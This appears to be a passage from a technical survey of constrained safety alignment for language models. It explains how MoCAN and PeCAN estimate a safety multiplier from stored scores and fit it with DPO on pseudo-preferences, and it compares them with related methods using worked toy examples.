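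They also found that best-of-$n$ sampling comes close to the highest possible reward at every KL divergence they tested, which makes the concentrated weights less worrying. If the estimator in effect describes a best-of-128 policy for the combined reward, that policy should be nearly optimal for a larger KL penalty $\beta$. In the normal model with $s=2$, that policy's divergence of 3.86 nats corresponds to $\beta\approx0.7$. The estimated multiplier would then suit a policy that stays much closer to the reference model than the exact optimum for $\beta=0.1$. The predicted gains nevertheless agree well with those of the trained models, perhaps because training also stops well short of that optimum.

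### Other ways to estimate the same term

Reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning uses the same log-average of exponentials. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, introduce A\*-PO, which also has two stages. The first samples $N$ responses to each prompt from the reference model and stores

$$\hat V(x)=\beta\log\!\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}\right).$$

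This is one prompt's term in the estimated dual function, without the safety score. The second stage trains the model so that $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ matches $r-\hat V$, which avoids sampling several responses per prompt during training.

Brantley and colleagues also note that the logarithm biases the estimate. Their rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and they show that the bias shrinks quickly with $N$ as long as the reference model solves each problem with some minimum probability. For safety, the corresponding condition is that the reference model gives safe responses often enough for them to appear in the sample.

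They use only eight responses per prompt. They set $\beta$ to 0.5 in the first stage, because a larger value gives a smoother estimate, and to 0.001 in the second. If the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, the true value at $\beta=0.5$ is 0.25, and eight responses give an average estimate of 0.21. At $\beta=0.001$ the true value is almost 1, but 43% of sets of eight responses contain no correct answer and give an estimate of 0, so the average estimate is about 0.57.

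This approach is harder to apply to Huang and colleagues' method, because the correct multiplier depends on $\beta$ and an error in the multiplier changes which responses the target favours. An error in $\hat V$ does not have this effect, because it shifts the target for every response to a prompt by the same amount. In the three-response example, a developer who solved the dual at $\beta=1$ and trained at $\beta=0.1$ would use about twice the right multiplier.

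The $\log I$ limit appears in this line of work too. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (2026) analyses A\*-PO and a related method, OAPL, in a form in which the log-average comes from the same group of $G$ responses that the model trains on. Each response's target for the log-ratio between the new and the old policy is then

$$\frac{r_i}{\beta}-\log\!\left(\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}e^{r_j/\beta}\right)\;\le\;\log G.$$

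The sum is at least as large as its $i$-th term, which gives the bound. With a group of eight, no response's target can exceed eight times its old probability, however small $\beta$ is.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids estimating the normalizer by replacing each response's reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. If the rewards have no ties, these quantiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so the normalizer is exactly $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$. The developer still has to estimate each quantile, so some sampling error remains, and the paper compares the noise of the two approaches.

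Using quantiles also keeps the tilt small enough to estimate from a modest sample. At $\beta=0.1$, the tilted policy is 1.3 nats from the reference model, and 128 responses have an effective sample size of about 26. However, quantiles discard the size of the differences between responses, so a slightly better answer and a far better one can receive the same credit.

Converting rewards to quantiles is also hard to combine with a multiplier. If the developer converts reward and safety separately, their weighted sum no longer has a known distribution, so its normalizer again has to be estimated from samples. Taking the quantile of $r+\lambda g$ keeps the normalizer exact, but the ranking of responses then changes with $\lambda$, and the objective is no longer the Lagrangian of the original problem. Minimizing the one-variable dual function would therefore not give the right multiplier for this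 new objective.

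## One preference fit on the combined reward

With an estimate $\hat\lambda$ of the multiplier, the developer can include the safety requirement in the combined reward $r+\hat\lambda g$ and train the model without a constraint. Huang and colleagues do this with a single DPO run in MoCAN (Model-based Constrained Alignment via Dualization), their algorithm for developers who already have a reward model and a safety model. DPO needs labelled pairs, but no annotator has compared responses by the combined reward, so MoCAN labels the pairs artificially.

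### The procedure

Once the stored scores have given $\hat\lambda$, three steps remain:

1. Take a prompt with two responses, $y_1$ and $y_0$, and compute the combined reward $s=r+\hat\lambda g$ of each.
2. Label $y_1$ as preferred with probability $\sigma(s(x,y_1)-s(x,y_0))$, and $y_0$ otherwise.
3. Do the same for every pair, then run DPO once on the labelled pairs, with the same reference model and the same $\beta$ as in the search for $\hat\lambda$.

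Huang and colleagues call these random labels pseudo-preferences. The pairs can come from the reference model or from an existing preference dataset. If they come from a dataset, the developer keeps the responses and replaces the human labels. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues make three passes over the roughly 27,000 training pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. They train only a small set of added weights, a common resource-saving method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

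The developer knows both scores exactly but still draws the label at random, because a DPO label records only which response won. The size of the difference therefore has to show up in how often each response wins. If the developer always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred, a tiny difference and a huge one would produce the same data.

The developer can compute the labels with $g$ instead of $h$, because the constant $\hat\lambda(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]+b)$ cancels in the difference between the two scores. The margin $b$ therefore affects the labels only through $\hat\lambda$.

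The correct multiplier depends on $\beta$. In the three-response example, if a developer kept the multiplier computed for $\beta=1$ but ran DPO with $\beta=0.1$, the best policy would give B almost every time, and safety would rise by 1 instead of the required 0.5.

### Why the fit recovers the tilted policy

For a pair of responses, write $\Delta s$ for the difference in combined reward, and $u$ for the corresponding difference in the model's scaled log-ratios:

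$$\Delta s=s(x,y_1)-s(x,y_0),\qquad u=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0|x)}.$$

The label favours $y_1$ with probability $p=\sigma(\Delta s)$, so the pair's average DPO loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(u)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-u).$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $u$ is $\sigma(u)-p$, which increases with $u$ and is zero only at $u=\Delta s$. The loss on each pair is therefore smallest when the difference between the model's scaled log-ratios equals the difference in combined reward.

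The tilted policy has this property because its closed form gives $\beta\log(\pi_{\hat\lambda}/\pi_{\text{ref}})=s$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. It is the only policy that has it for all pairs. If $u=\Delta s$ for every pair of responses to a prompt, then $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})-s$ is the same for every response, so $\pi_\theta$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(s/\beta)$. Its probabilities sum to one, so it equals $\pi_{\hat\lambda}$.

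The three-response example confirms this. At $\lambda^*=1.195$ the combined rewards of A, B and C are 0.805, 2.195 and 1.195, and the tilted policy gives them probabilities of 0.250, 0.602 and 0.148.

| Pair | Difference in combined reward | Probability that the label favours the first | Difference in log-ratios under the tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −1.390 | 0.199 | −1.390 |
| A and C | −0.390 | 0.404 | −0.390 |
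| B and C | 1.000 | 0.731 | 1.000 |

Even a perfect fit leaves some loss, because the labels are random. For A and B, the average loss starts at 0.693 and cannot fall below 0.499, the entropy of the label. A developer can compute this minimum for the whole dataset from the stored scores. If the training loss falls well below it, the model is memorizing individual labels.

Huang and colleagues state two conditions for the equivalence: a large enough set of pseudo-preferences and a network that can represent every policy. Real training satisfies neither condition exactly. Their paper refers to Liu and colleagues for the proof, which adapts an earlier result about DPO.

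### Labels drawn only once

If the developer draws one label for each pair and reuses it in every pass, the loss on A and B has no minimum at $u = -1.390$. When the label favours B, the loss is $-\log\sigma(-u)$, which keeps falling as $u$ goes to minus infinity. One time in five the label favours A, the unsafe response, and training then keeps pushing the model towards it.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* for a simple case in which no response appears in two pairs and the model has a separate parameter for each response. The ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected response's, relative to the same ratio under the reference model, goes to infinity for every $\beta>0$. A larger $\beta$ only slows the growth. They consider the case realistic because datasets usually have only one or a few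 labels per pair and models have far more parameters than there are pairs.

In practice a network shares its parameters across prompts. If the labels favour the safe response in four out of five of many similar pairs, a network that cannot tell the pairs apart learns a probability close to the right one. A short training run also ends before the log-ratios grow very large. But even low-rank adaptation of a seven-billion-parameter model usually trains millions of weights, easily enough to memorize 27,000 labels.

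The simplest remedy is to use the probability $p$ in the loss instead of a drawn label. The average loss above then becomes the actual loss, with a finite minimum for each pair. This takes almost no extra computation, because the developer has already computed the scores. Drawing new labels for each pass also helps, but less.

Neither change helps much when the score difference is large. The label probability is 0.993 for a difference of 5 and 0.99995 for a difference of 10, so a contrary label turns up about once in 150 draws for the former and once in 22,000 for the latter. Random labels for such pairs are therefore nearly always the same as fixed ones. Differences of this size are plausible because the score models used by Huang and colleagues have ranges of 30 to 40 points. Using $p$ directly gives a finite target, but the gradient becomes small well before $u$ reaches it. For a difference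 of 10, the gradient at $u=5$ is only about 1% of its initial size, so training would stop well short of the tilted policy on pairs with large differences.

### When DPO departs from reward maximization

A 2026 analysis makes the equivalence depend on the reference model. According to Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, DPO and reward maximization have the same objective if and only if every pair in the data satisfies

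$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-|x)}>-\frac{r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)}{\beta}.$$

The inequality means that the best KL-penalized policy produces the preferred response more often than the rejected one. If the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, the best policy may still favour it despite the reward, while DPO keeps training towards the preferred one.

Yang and colleagues tested the condition on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta=0.1$ and found that 45.5% of preference pairs violate it. The reward term on the right had an average absolute value of only 0.20, while the log-ratio on the left had a standard deviation of 46.69. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in length, since a longer response has a lower total probability. The violation rate also depends on the scale of the reward. At $\beta=0.1$, an average of 0.20 corresponds to a reward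 difference of 0.02, far smaller than typical score differences in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

The three-response example violates the condition, yet the fit still works. The combined reward ranks C above A by 0.390, but the reference model produces A 2.5 times as often, so the best policy still produces A more often than C. A pseudo-preference favours A 40% of the time, and the average loss is lowest at the correct difference of −0.390. For A and B the condition holds, but a fixed label still drives the log-ratios to infinity. The fit depends on whether the labels have the right probabilities, so "if and only if" is too strong. In a clarification attached to their proofs, Yang and colleagues accept that the algebra behind DPO holds whether or not the condition is met, and they trace the divergence to a loss that always pushes the same winner upwards.

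Experiments by Yang and colleagues show that DPO with fixed labels performs worse with a bad reference model. To create bad reference models, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then trained on the remaining pairs, using either DPO or their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO). On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of everyday requests, the length-controlled win rates were 15% to 17% with DPO and 24% to 28% with CPO. The difference was much smaller with the original reference model, at 25.1% for DPO and 26.6% for CPO.

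CPO adds a margin to the loss, which pushes the policy to favour the preferred response by more than the reward difference requires. This helps if a developer wants the response humans prefer to become the more likely one, regardless of the reference model. The margin is a problem for MoCAN because, with random labels, it pushes $u$ beyond $\Delta s$, and $\hat\lambda$ is correct only for the policy at $u=\Delta s$.

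### Responses that the data leave out

The proof requires the right difference between every two responses to a prompt, but a dataset may contain only one pair per prompt. In the three-response example, suppose the dataset contains only the pair A and B. The fit then makes B about 2.4 times as likely as A but does not determine the probability of C. The tilted policy minimizes the loss, but so does a policy that gives C 90% of the time, which is safe but has an average reward of only 0.13. If the dataset contains only the pair B and C, a policy that gives the unsafe response A 90% of the time also minimizes the loss.

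Fisch and colleagues prove a similar result for fixed labels. Some policies that minimize the DPO loss put nearly all probability on responses that never appear in the data and almost none on the preferred responses that do. The KL-penalized objective would rule out such policies because it scores every response the model gives. The DPO loss also contains the reference model, but only through the ratio of its probabilities for the two responses in a pair.

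The preference pairs determine the whole policy only if they link all the responses to a given prompt with one another. Yang and colleagues state this condition as a connected comparison graph, in which responses are points and pairs are lines between them. Responses A and C need not be paired if both are paired with B. No dataset can link all possible responses of a language model, so the policy on the unlinked responses depends on how the network generalizes. Starting training from the reference model makes a sudden jump to an unseen response less likely but does not rule it out.

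An advantage of MoCAN over DPO on human labels is that a new comparison needs only two scores. The developer can therefore use all 8,128 pairs among the 128 responses that Huang and colleagues stored for each prompt to estimate $\hat\lambda$, with no further annotation or generation.

### Networks that cannot express the tilted policy

Even unlimited data and perfect optimization do not guarantee a good result when the network is too limited. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then fits the closest reward function the network can express. The measure of closeness weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the result can depend on which pairs the developer collected.

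Their example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and a reference model that produces each equally often. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. If nearly all pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO correctly learns that the first is better and makes it more likely. This makes the second response, which is the best of the three, less likely. With $\beta=10$, the average reward falls from 1 to 0.97, whereas direct reward maximization would raise it to about 1.02. If most pairs compare the first response with the second, DPO moves $\theta$ in the right direction.

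The same failure can make a model less safe. Suppose a network in our three-response example can only change how often it answers, by multiplying the probabilities of A and B by the same factor relative to the refusal C. With $\beta=1$ and data that compare only B with C, DPO trains the network to answer more often, so the unsafe answer A becomes more common along with B. Average safety falls from 0 to −0.14, even though the combined reward ranks A below both other responses.

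If the pairs come from the reference model instead, average safety falls only to −0.02, close to the −0.03 of direct reward maximization. Both still fall short of the margin of 0.5, because the multiplier of 1.195 was calculated assuming an unrestricted policy. This network would need a multiplier of about 2.73.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives each response in the data an extra adjustable number. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the network cannot express, and a penalty limits them to that part. The researchers trained three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, Llama 3.1-8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly before this training. After training on a general preference dataset, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training data came from the benchmark itself, it answered 46.6%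 correctly with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

These gains do not show that limited networks cause most of DPO's errors, since the extra numbers could also absorb noise in the labels. The theory is also for large $\beta$, where the policy stays near the reference model, while Huang and colleagues train with $\beta=0.1$. For MoCAN, the source of the pairs matters in practice, even though it does not affect the ideal solution.

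### Fitting the scores directly

The developer already knows $\Delta s$, so the model can learn it without any labels. The loss is then the squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u-\Delta s)^2\big].$$

Fisch and colleagues call this approach reward model distillation and prove that it is equivalent to KL-penalized reward maximization when the data is sufficiently diverse. REBEL uses the same loss but samples new responses during training. MoCAN could do this too without any other change, because $\hat\lambda$ and the stored scores would stay the same.

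Random labels discard a lot of information. Learning the difference between A and B to within about 0.25 from labels alone would take around 100 draws for that pair. The squared error uses the exact value of −1.390 from the start, and its gradient does not fade for large differences. It also has a finite minimum for every pair, so it avoids the drift to infinity.

The squared error also works better with a limited network, provided that the pairs come from the reference model. In the answer-or-refuse example it finds exactly the policy that direct reward maximization would find. More generally, Gopalan and colleagues show that reward maximization with large $\beta$ changes the network's weights by approximately

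$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,F^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[s\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big],$$

where the gradient is taken at the reference model and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, the average outer product of that gradient with itself. Replacing $u$ in the squared error with its linear approximation and solving the least-squares problem gives the same change. The logistic loss of DPO generally gives a different one, because it gives less weight to pairs with large score differences.

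That lower weight can be useful when the scores are wrong. A pair with a score difference of 20 contributes 100 times as much to the initial squared error as a pair with a difference of 2, so a few extreme errors in the safety model's scores could dominate training. With DPO, the gradient of each pair's loss with respect to $u$ has magnitude at most 1. Like DPO, the squared error does not determine the probabilities of unlinked responses.

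Fisch and colleagues address wrong scores by training against a family of reward models and maximizing the worst-case improvement, which amounts to adding another KL term to the loss. Their distilled models performed about as well as DPO models when the preference data were unbiased, and better when the data were biased. Using such a family in MoCAN would also require changing the multiplier, because $\hat\lambda$ solves the constrained problem for only one reward model and one safety model.

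### Reinforcement learning on a fixed reward

A developer can also train on the combined reward with PPO. If the model starts to give a response that was missing from the stored data, the score models and the KL penalty apply to that response immediately. PPO also optimizes the actual objective, so it trains a limited network toward the best policy the network can express. Gopalan and colleagues note that if the reward is correct, exact reward maximization can never lower the average reward below the reference model's.

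Fixing $\hat\lambda$ keeps the reward the same throughout the run, which removes one source of instability found in Safe RLHF, where the reward changes during training. Huang and colleagues still prefer DPO because PPO can be unstable even with a fixed reward. DPO and the squared error can also work entirely from stored responses.

### One fit, repeated fits and a multiplier chosen by hand

Liu and colleagues' constrained DPO fits the model repeatedly and updates the multiplier using the measured cost of each trained model, so a higher multiplier can compensate if the network falls short of the tilted policy. MoCAN has no such correction, so a developer who wants one has to measure the trained model's safety and, if it misses the margin, train again. Stepwise alignment, which Wachi and colleagues introduced in 2024, also avoids repeated fits by training first for reward and then for safety,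 but the developer has to supply the multiplier. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, stepwise alignment's guarantees depend on the gap between the chosen multiplier and the optimal one, which can be arbitrarily large. Since $\pi_\lambda$ is proportional to $\pi_0\exp(\lambda g/\beta)$, a developer could combine MoCAN with stepwise alignment by estimating $\hat\lambda$ from stored scores and using it in the safety step, with the reward-trained model as the reference and $\beta/\hat\lambda$ as the KL weight.

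## The version that needs only preference data

MoCAN needs a reward model and a safety model to label its pairs. A developer may have neither model and only have a dataset in which annotators marked the more helpful and the safer response in each pair. For this case, Huang and colleagues propose PeCAN (Preference-based Constrained Alignment via Dualization), which trains two language models on these labels and uses their probabilities in place of the reward and safety models' scores.

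### Scores from two trained models

The developer runs DPO twice from the reference model, once on the helpfulness labels to get a policy $\pi_r$ and once on the safety labels to get $\pi_g$. Neither run has a constraint. If each run finds the exact optimum for its labels, the closed form of the best policy can be solved for the score:

$$r-\beta\log Z_r(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\text{ref}}},\qquad g-\beta\log Z_g(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_g}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}.$$

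Each right-hand side is an *implicit score*, which can be computed from just two log-probabilities. The term subtracted on the left depends only on the prompt, and the developer doesn't know it because computing $Z_g(x)$ requires $g$.

In the three-response example with $\beta=1$, exact training would give these policies:

| Response | $\pi_r$ | $\pi_g$ | $\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | $\log(\pi_g/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
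|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.784 | 0.119 | 0.450 | −1.434 |
| B | 0.173 | 0.528 | −0.550 | 0.566 |
| C | 0.042 | 0.352 | −1.550 | 0.566 |

The last column equals $g-0.434$ for all three responses, and the column before it equals $r-1.550$.

### Why the unknown terms cancel

The safety constraint compares two averages of $g$. Inserting the implicit score into each gives

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]&=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_g}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_g(x)],\\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]&=-\beta\,d+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_g(x)],\qquad d=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_g}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_g).\end{aligned}$$

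Both policies answer the same prompts, so the unknown term is the same in both lines. Subtracting removes it and turns the constraint into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_g}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]+d\;\ge\;\frac{b}{\beta}.$$

The unknown term cancels because the margin form is shift-invariant. With an absolute threshold, there would be nothing to subtract, and the term would remain. The number $d$ is a plain average over responses from the reference model, so its estimate does not have the bias of the softmax average.

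In the dual function, the unknown terms are still present for each prompt. They do not depend on the response, so they come out of the logarithm as separate terms. The safety part is $\lambda(\log Z_g(x)-\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_g(x)])$, which averages to zero over prompts. The helpfulness part, $\log Z_r(x)$, does not involve $\lambda$ and cannot change the location of the minimum. PeCAN therefore minimizes

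$$\tilde D(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_x\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\exp\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\lambda\Big(\log\frac{\pi_g}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+d-\frac b\beta\Big)\right).$$

The developer needs three log-probabilities for each stored response, one from each model, and the search for $\hat\lambda$ runs exactly as before.

In the example, $d\approx0.434$. Adding it to the last column of the table gives the original safety scores, −1, 1 and 1. With $b=0.5$ the function becomes $\log(0.7844\,e^{-1.5\lambda}+0.2156\,e^{0.5\lambda})$, and its minimum is at $\lambda^*=\tfrac12\log(3\cdot0.7844/0.2156)\approx1.195$, as before. The minimum value is −0.649. Since $\tilde D(\lambda)$ equals $(D(\lambda)-D(0))/\beta$, this is how much the safety requirement lowers the best objective, and a developer can compute it without knowing $r$ or $g$.

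Huang and colleagues also give an equivalent formula that averages over responses from $\pi_r$ instead of the reference model. It is not always easier to estimate. In the example, the constrained optimum is 0.65 nats from $\pi_r$ but only 0.20 from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, because $\pi_r$, the most helpful policy, shifts probability towards the unsafe answer and the safety term has to shift it back.

For the final fit, PeCAN labels pairs with the score

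$$s(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\hat\lambda\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_g(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

For any two responses to a prompt, the difference in $s$ equals the difference in combined reward. For example, B scores 1.390 higher than A under both $s$ and $r+\lambda^* g$. The developer draws pseudo-preferences from these differences for the pairs already in the dataset and runs DPO a third time.

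### Models trained with another penalty

The two preliminary models need not have the same $\beta$ as the final one. If their runs used $\beta_r$ and $\beta_g$, the implicit scores are $\beta_r\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $\beta_g\log(\pi_g/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the exponent in the dual becomes

$$\frac{\beta_r}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\lambda\left(\frac{\beta_g}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{\pi_g}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+d\Big)-\frac b\beta\right).$$

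The labelling score changes in the same way. This lets a developer reuse an existing aligned model if it was trained from the same reference model with a known penalty. Huang and colleagues rely on this change because they train the preliminary models at $\beta=0.1$ and some of the final ones at 0.025.

Leaving out the correction can make the result less safe. Suppose the safety model in the example comes from a run with $\beta_g=0.5$. Its log-ratios are then twice as far apart as they would be with $\beta_g=1$, and a developer who ignores this would overestimate every safety gain by a factor of two. The final policy would raise average safety by 0.25 instead of the required 0.5.

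### How good implicit scores are

All of this assumes that DPO finds the exact optimum. That is unlikely with one human label per pair, because fixed labels push the log-ratios past the true score differences.

Huang and colleagues check the scores against held-out human labels. They use $\sigma$ to convert each score difference into a predicted probability that annotators prefer a response, then compare it with how often annotators chose that response. If the scores are well calibrated, annotators should choose responses with a predicted probability of 70% in 70% of cases. Overall, the score models used for MoCAN were better calibrated than the log-probabilities of the DPO models, which the researchers say partly explains why PeCAN performs slightly worse. They show the calibration results in plots, without a summary number. The score models came ready-made from Safe RLHF, so differences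 in training data could explain some of the gap.

Calibration matters because the method relies on the size of score differences as well as their sign. Rescaling easily fixes an error that is purely one of scale, but it can't fix a wrong ranking. To rescale, the developer can choose $\beta_g$ so that $\sigma$ of the scaled log-ratio differences matches held-out labels, instead of using the value from training, and can choose $\beta_r$ the same way.

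In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran controlled comparisons of how accurately implicit and ordinary reward models rank responses. They fine-tuned three language models both as ordinary reward models and with DPO. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two kinds of score were about equally accurate. On other datasets, the ordinary reward models were more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit scores were 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst. The implicit scores were also less accurate when the prompts came from the same source but another model had written the responses. PeCAN's case is similar because it computes implicit scores for fresh samples from the reference model, which may not resemble the responses in the preference dataset.

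In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap to implicit scores' dependence on exact wording. An ordinary reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole response, whereas an implicit score sums the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. Training that raises the implicit score of one refusal may therefore leave the score of a differently worded refusal unchanged or even lower it. In their tests on six models, implicit scores lost more accuracy than ordinary reward models when the responses were paraphrased or translated, but did as well or better when the topic changed to mathematics or code.

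They also argue against the idea that implicit scores fail because the same network has to generate good responses. A small model recognised Hamiltonian cycles (closed routes through a graph that visit every point once) in new graphs with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the ordinary reward model, but could not produce a single correct one.

The gap looks much larger in *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences. The implicit score of an eight-billion-parameter DPO model picked the preferred response in 55.0% of safety pairs, barely better than chance, while the best listed reward model of that size reached 73.2%. These models had different training data, so this comparison is weaker evidence about implicit scoring itself than the controlled comparisons are.

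### Errors in the safety model and the meaning of the margin

Suppose the log-ratios of the two preliminary models contain errors $e_r$ and $e_g$. The log-probability of a response under the target is then off by

$$e_r+\lambda\,e_g,$$

apart from a normalizing constant. Errors in the safety model therefore count $\lambda$ times as much as errors in the helpfulness model. In the three-response example, B should be about four times as likely as C. If $\pi_g$ understates B's log-ratio by 0.5, B is only 2.2 times as likely at $\lambda=1.195$, and at $\lambda=3$ the useless refusal becomes the more common of the two.

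Both MoCAN and PeCAN multiply errors in the safety score by $\lambda$, but PeCAN's score is a log-ratio summed over tokens, so a small consistent bias grows with response length. If the log-probability under $\pi_g$ is off by 0.01 per token, the error is 3 after 300 tokens. At $\lambda=3.2$, a value Huang and colleagues used, this changes the target's log-probability by 9.6. When the preliminary models have a larger $\beta$ than the final one, the ratio $\beta_g/\beta$ increases the error further.

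One experiment suggests that errors in the helpfulness model do less damage. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* tests a related method that also represents the reward by a DPO model $\pi_r$. At $\lambda=3$, training $\pi_r$ on 1% of the data instead of all of it lowered the final model's helpfulness score from 0.14 to −0.69, while its safety score rose from 10.6 to 12.1. A few hundred pairs were enough to preserve most of the helpfulness, at least when the weight on safety was high.

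The margin $b$ also has a different meaning in PeCAN, which measures it in units of the implicit safety score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a separately trained safety model should use the same units, but real models differ in scale, so a margin of 2 in PeCAN may not necessarily correspond to the same required improvement as a margin of 2 in MoCAN. Developers using PeCAN also have no familiar scores to guide their choice of $b$.

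Huang and colleagues did not test whether PeCAN meets its constraint, on the grounds that it uses no reward or safety models. A developer can run a partial test without them by sampling from the final model, computing the average implicit safety score, and subtracting the reference model's average. This would show whether the third DPO run reached the required margin. Detecting a fault in $\pi_g$ would require human labels or an independent safety model, since $\pi_g$ is used both to set the target and to measure the result.

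### The target as a product of policies

Replacing both scores with log-ratios in the formula for the tilted policy gives

$$\pi_\lambda\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r+\lambda g)/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\cdot\left(\frac{\pi_g}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\lambda}=\;\pi_r\left(\frac{\pi_g}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

The target starts from the helpful policy and raises or lowers each response's probability according to how safety training changed it. Once a developer has $\pi_r$, $\pi_g$ and $\hat\lambda$, the third training run only trains a single network to match this target.

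One could skip that run and generate responses directly from the product. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) introduces an algorithm of this kind, which uses adjustable weights to combine separately trained policies while generating text. A new margin then needs only a new $\lambda$ and no training, but every later use of the model requires more computation. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) notes that combining the outputs of two models doubles decoding time and memory, and PeCAN's product involves three models.

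The usual procedure also introduces an error. The product applies to whole responses, but a practical decoder multiplies the two models' next-token probabilities and rescales them to sum to one at each step. Suppose A and B in the three-response example both begin with "Sure" and C begins with "Sorry". After "Sure", $\pi_r$ continues to A 82% of the time and $\pi_g$ continues to B 82% of the time. Because the two models put most of their probability on different continuations, the combined weights add up to only 0.65. Only C can follow "Sorry", so the weight there is 1. The exact product therefore reduces the weight of "Sure" by a factor of 0.65. The token-by-token decoder misses this factor because it chooses the first token before computing the weights of the continuations, then rescales those weights to sum to one.

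| Method | A | B | C | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact product | 0.250 | 0.602 | 0.148 | 0.50 |
| Token by token | 0.264 | 0.635 | 0.101 | 0.47 |
| Token by token, corrected with two candidates | 0.254 | 0.613 | 0.133 | 0.49 |

The decoder misses the margin even though both models and the multiplier are exactly right.

The last row of the table uses a correction analysed by Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*. The decoder generates several candidates and records $\rho$, the product of the totals it divided by, for each one. It starts with one candidate and goes through the others in turn, replacing the current candidate with the next with probability $\min(1,\rho_{\text{new}}/\rho_{\text{old}})$. This favours responses along which the policies disagreed less. They prove that, for any number of candidates,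 this method comes at least as close to the exact product distribution as drawing one candidate with probability proportional to $\rho$.

They tried the correction on policies specialised in helpfulness and harmlessness, with 17 candidates per prompt. It lowered the helpfulness score by 0.08 to 0.11 and raised the harmlessness score by 0.04 to 0.09, so uncorrected decoding erred in the same direction as in the toy example, though only slightly. In a separate speed test on mathematics problems, generating three candidates per prompt in parallel increased the waiting time by 16% to 20%. The correction becomes much less practical for long responses, because the number of candidates it needs can grow exponentially with length.

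Kurennoy and colleagues assume that all exponents are non-negative and add up to one. PeCAN's exponents add up to one, but $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has the exponent $-\lambda$. The correction still works, since it needs only positive values of $\rho$, but the negative exponent is risky for rare tokens. If the reference model gives a token a probability of one in a million and $\pi_g$ gives it one in ten thousand, the ratio is 100, and at $\lambda=3.2$ the token's weight grows by a factor of about 2.5 million. A small error in a tiny probability can then determine the output. Preliminary models with a weaker penalty avoid this, because the exponent of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for general penalties is $1-(\beta_r+\lambda\beta_g)/\beta$, which is non-negative if $\beta_r$ and $\beta_g$ are both at most $\beta/(1+\lambda)$.

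### Three trained models or two

PeCAN needs three DPO runs for one constraint and one more for each additional constraint. MoCAN needs one run if a reward model and a safety model already exist; otherwise the developer must train those two as well. "One-shot" therefore describes only the final, constrained fit. A developer who wants to try several margins can keep $\pi_r$ and $\pi_g$ and repeat only that last run.

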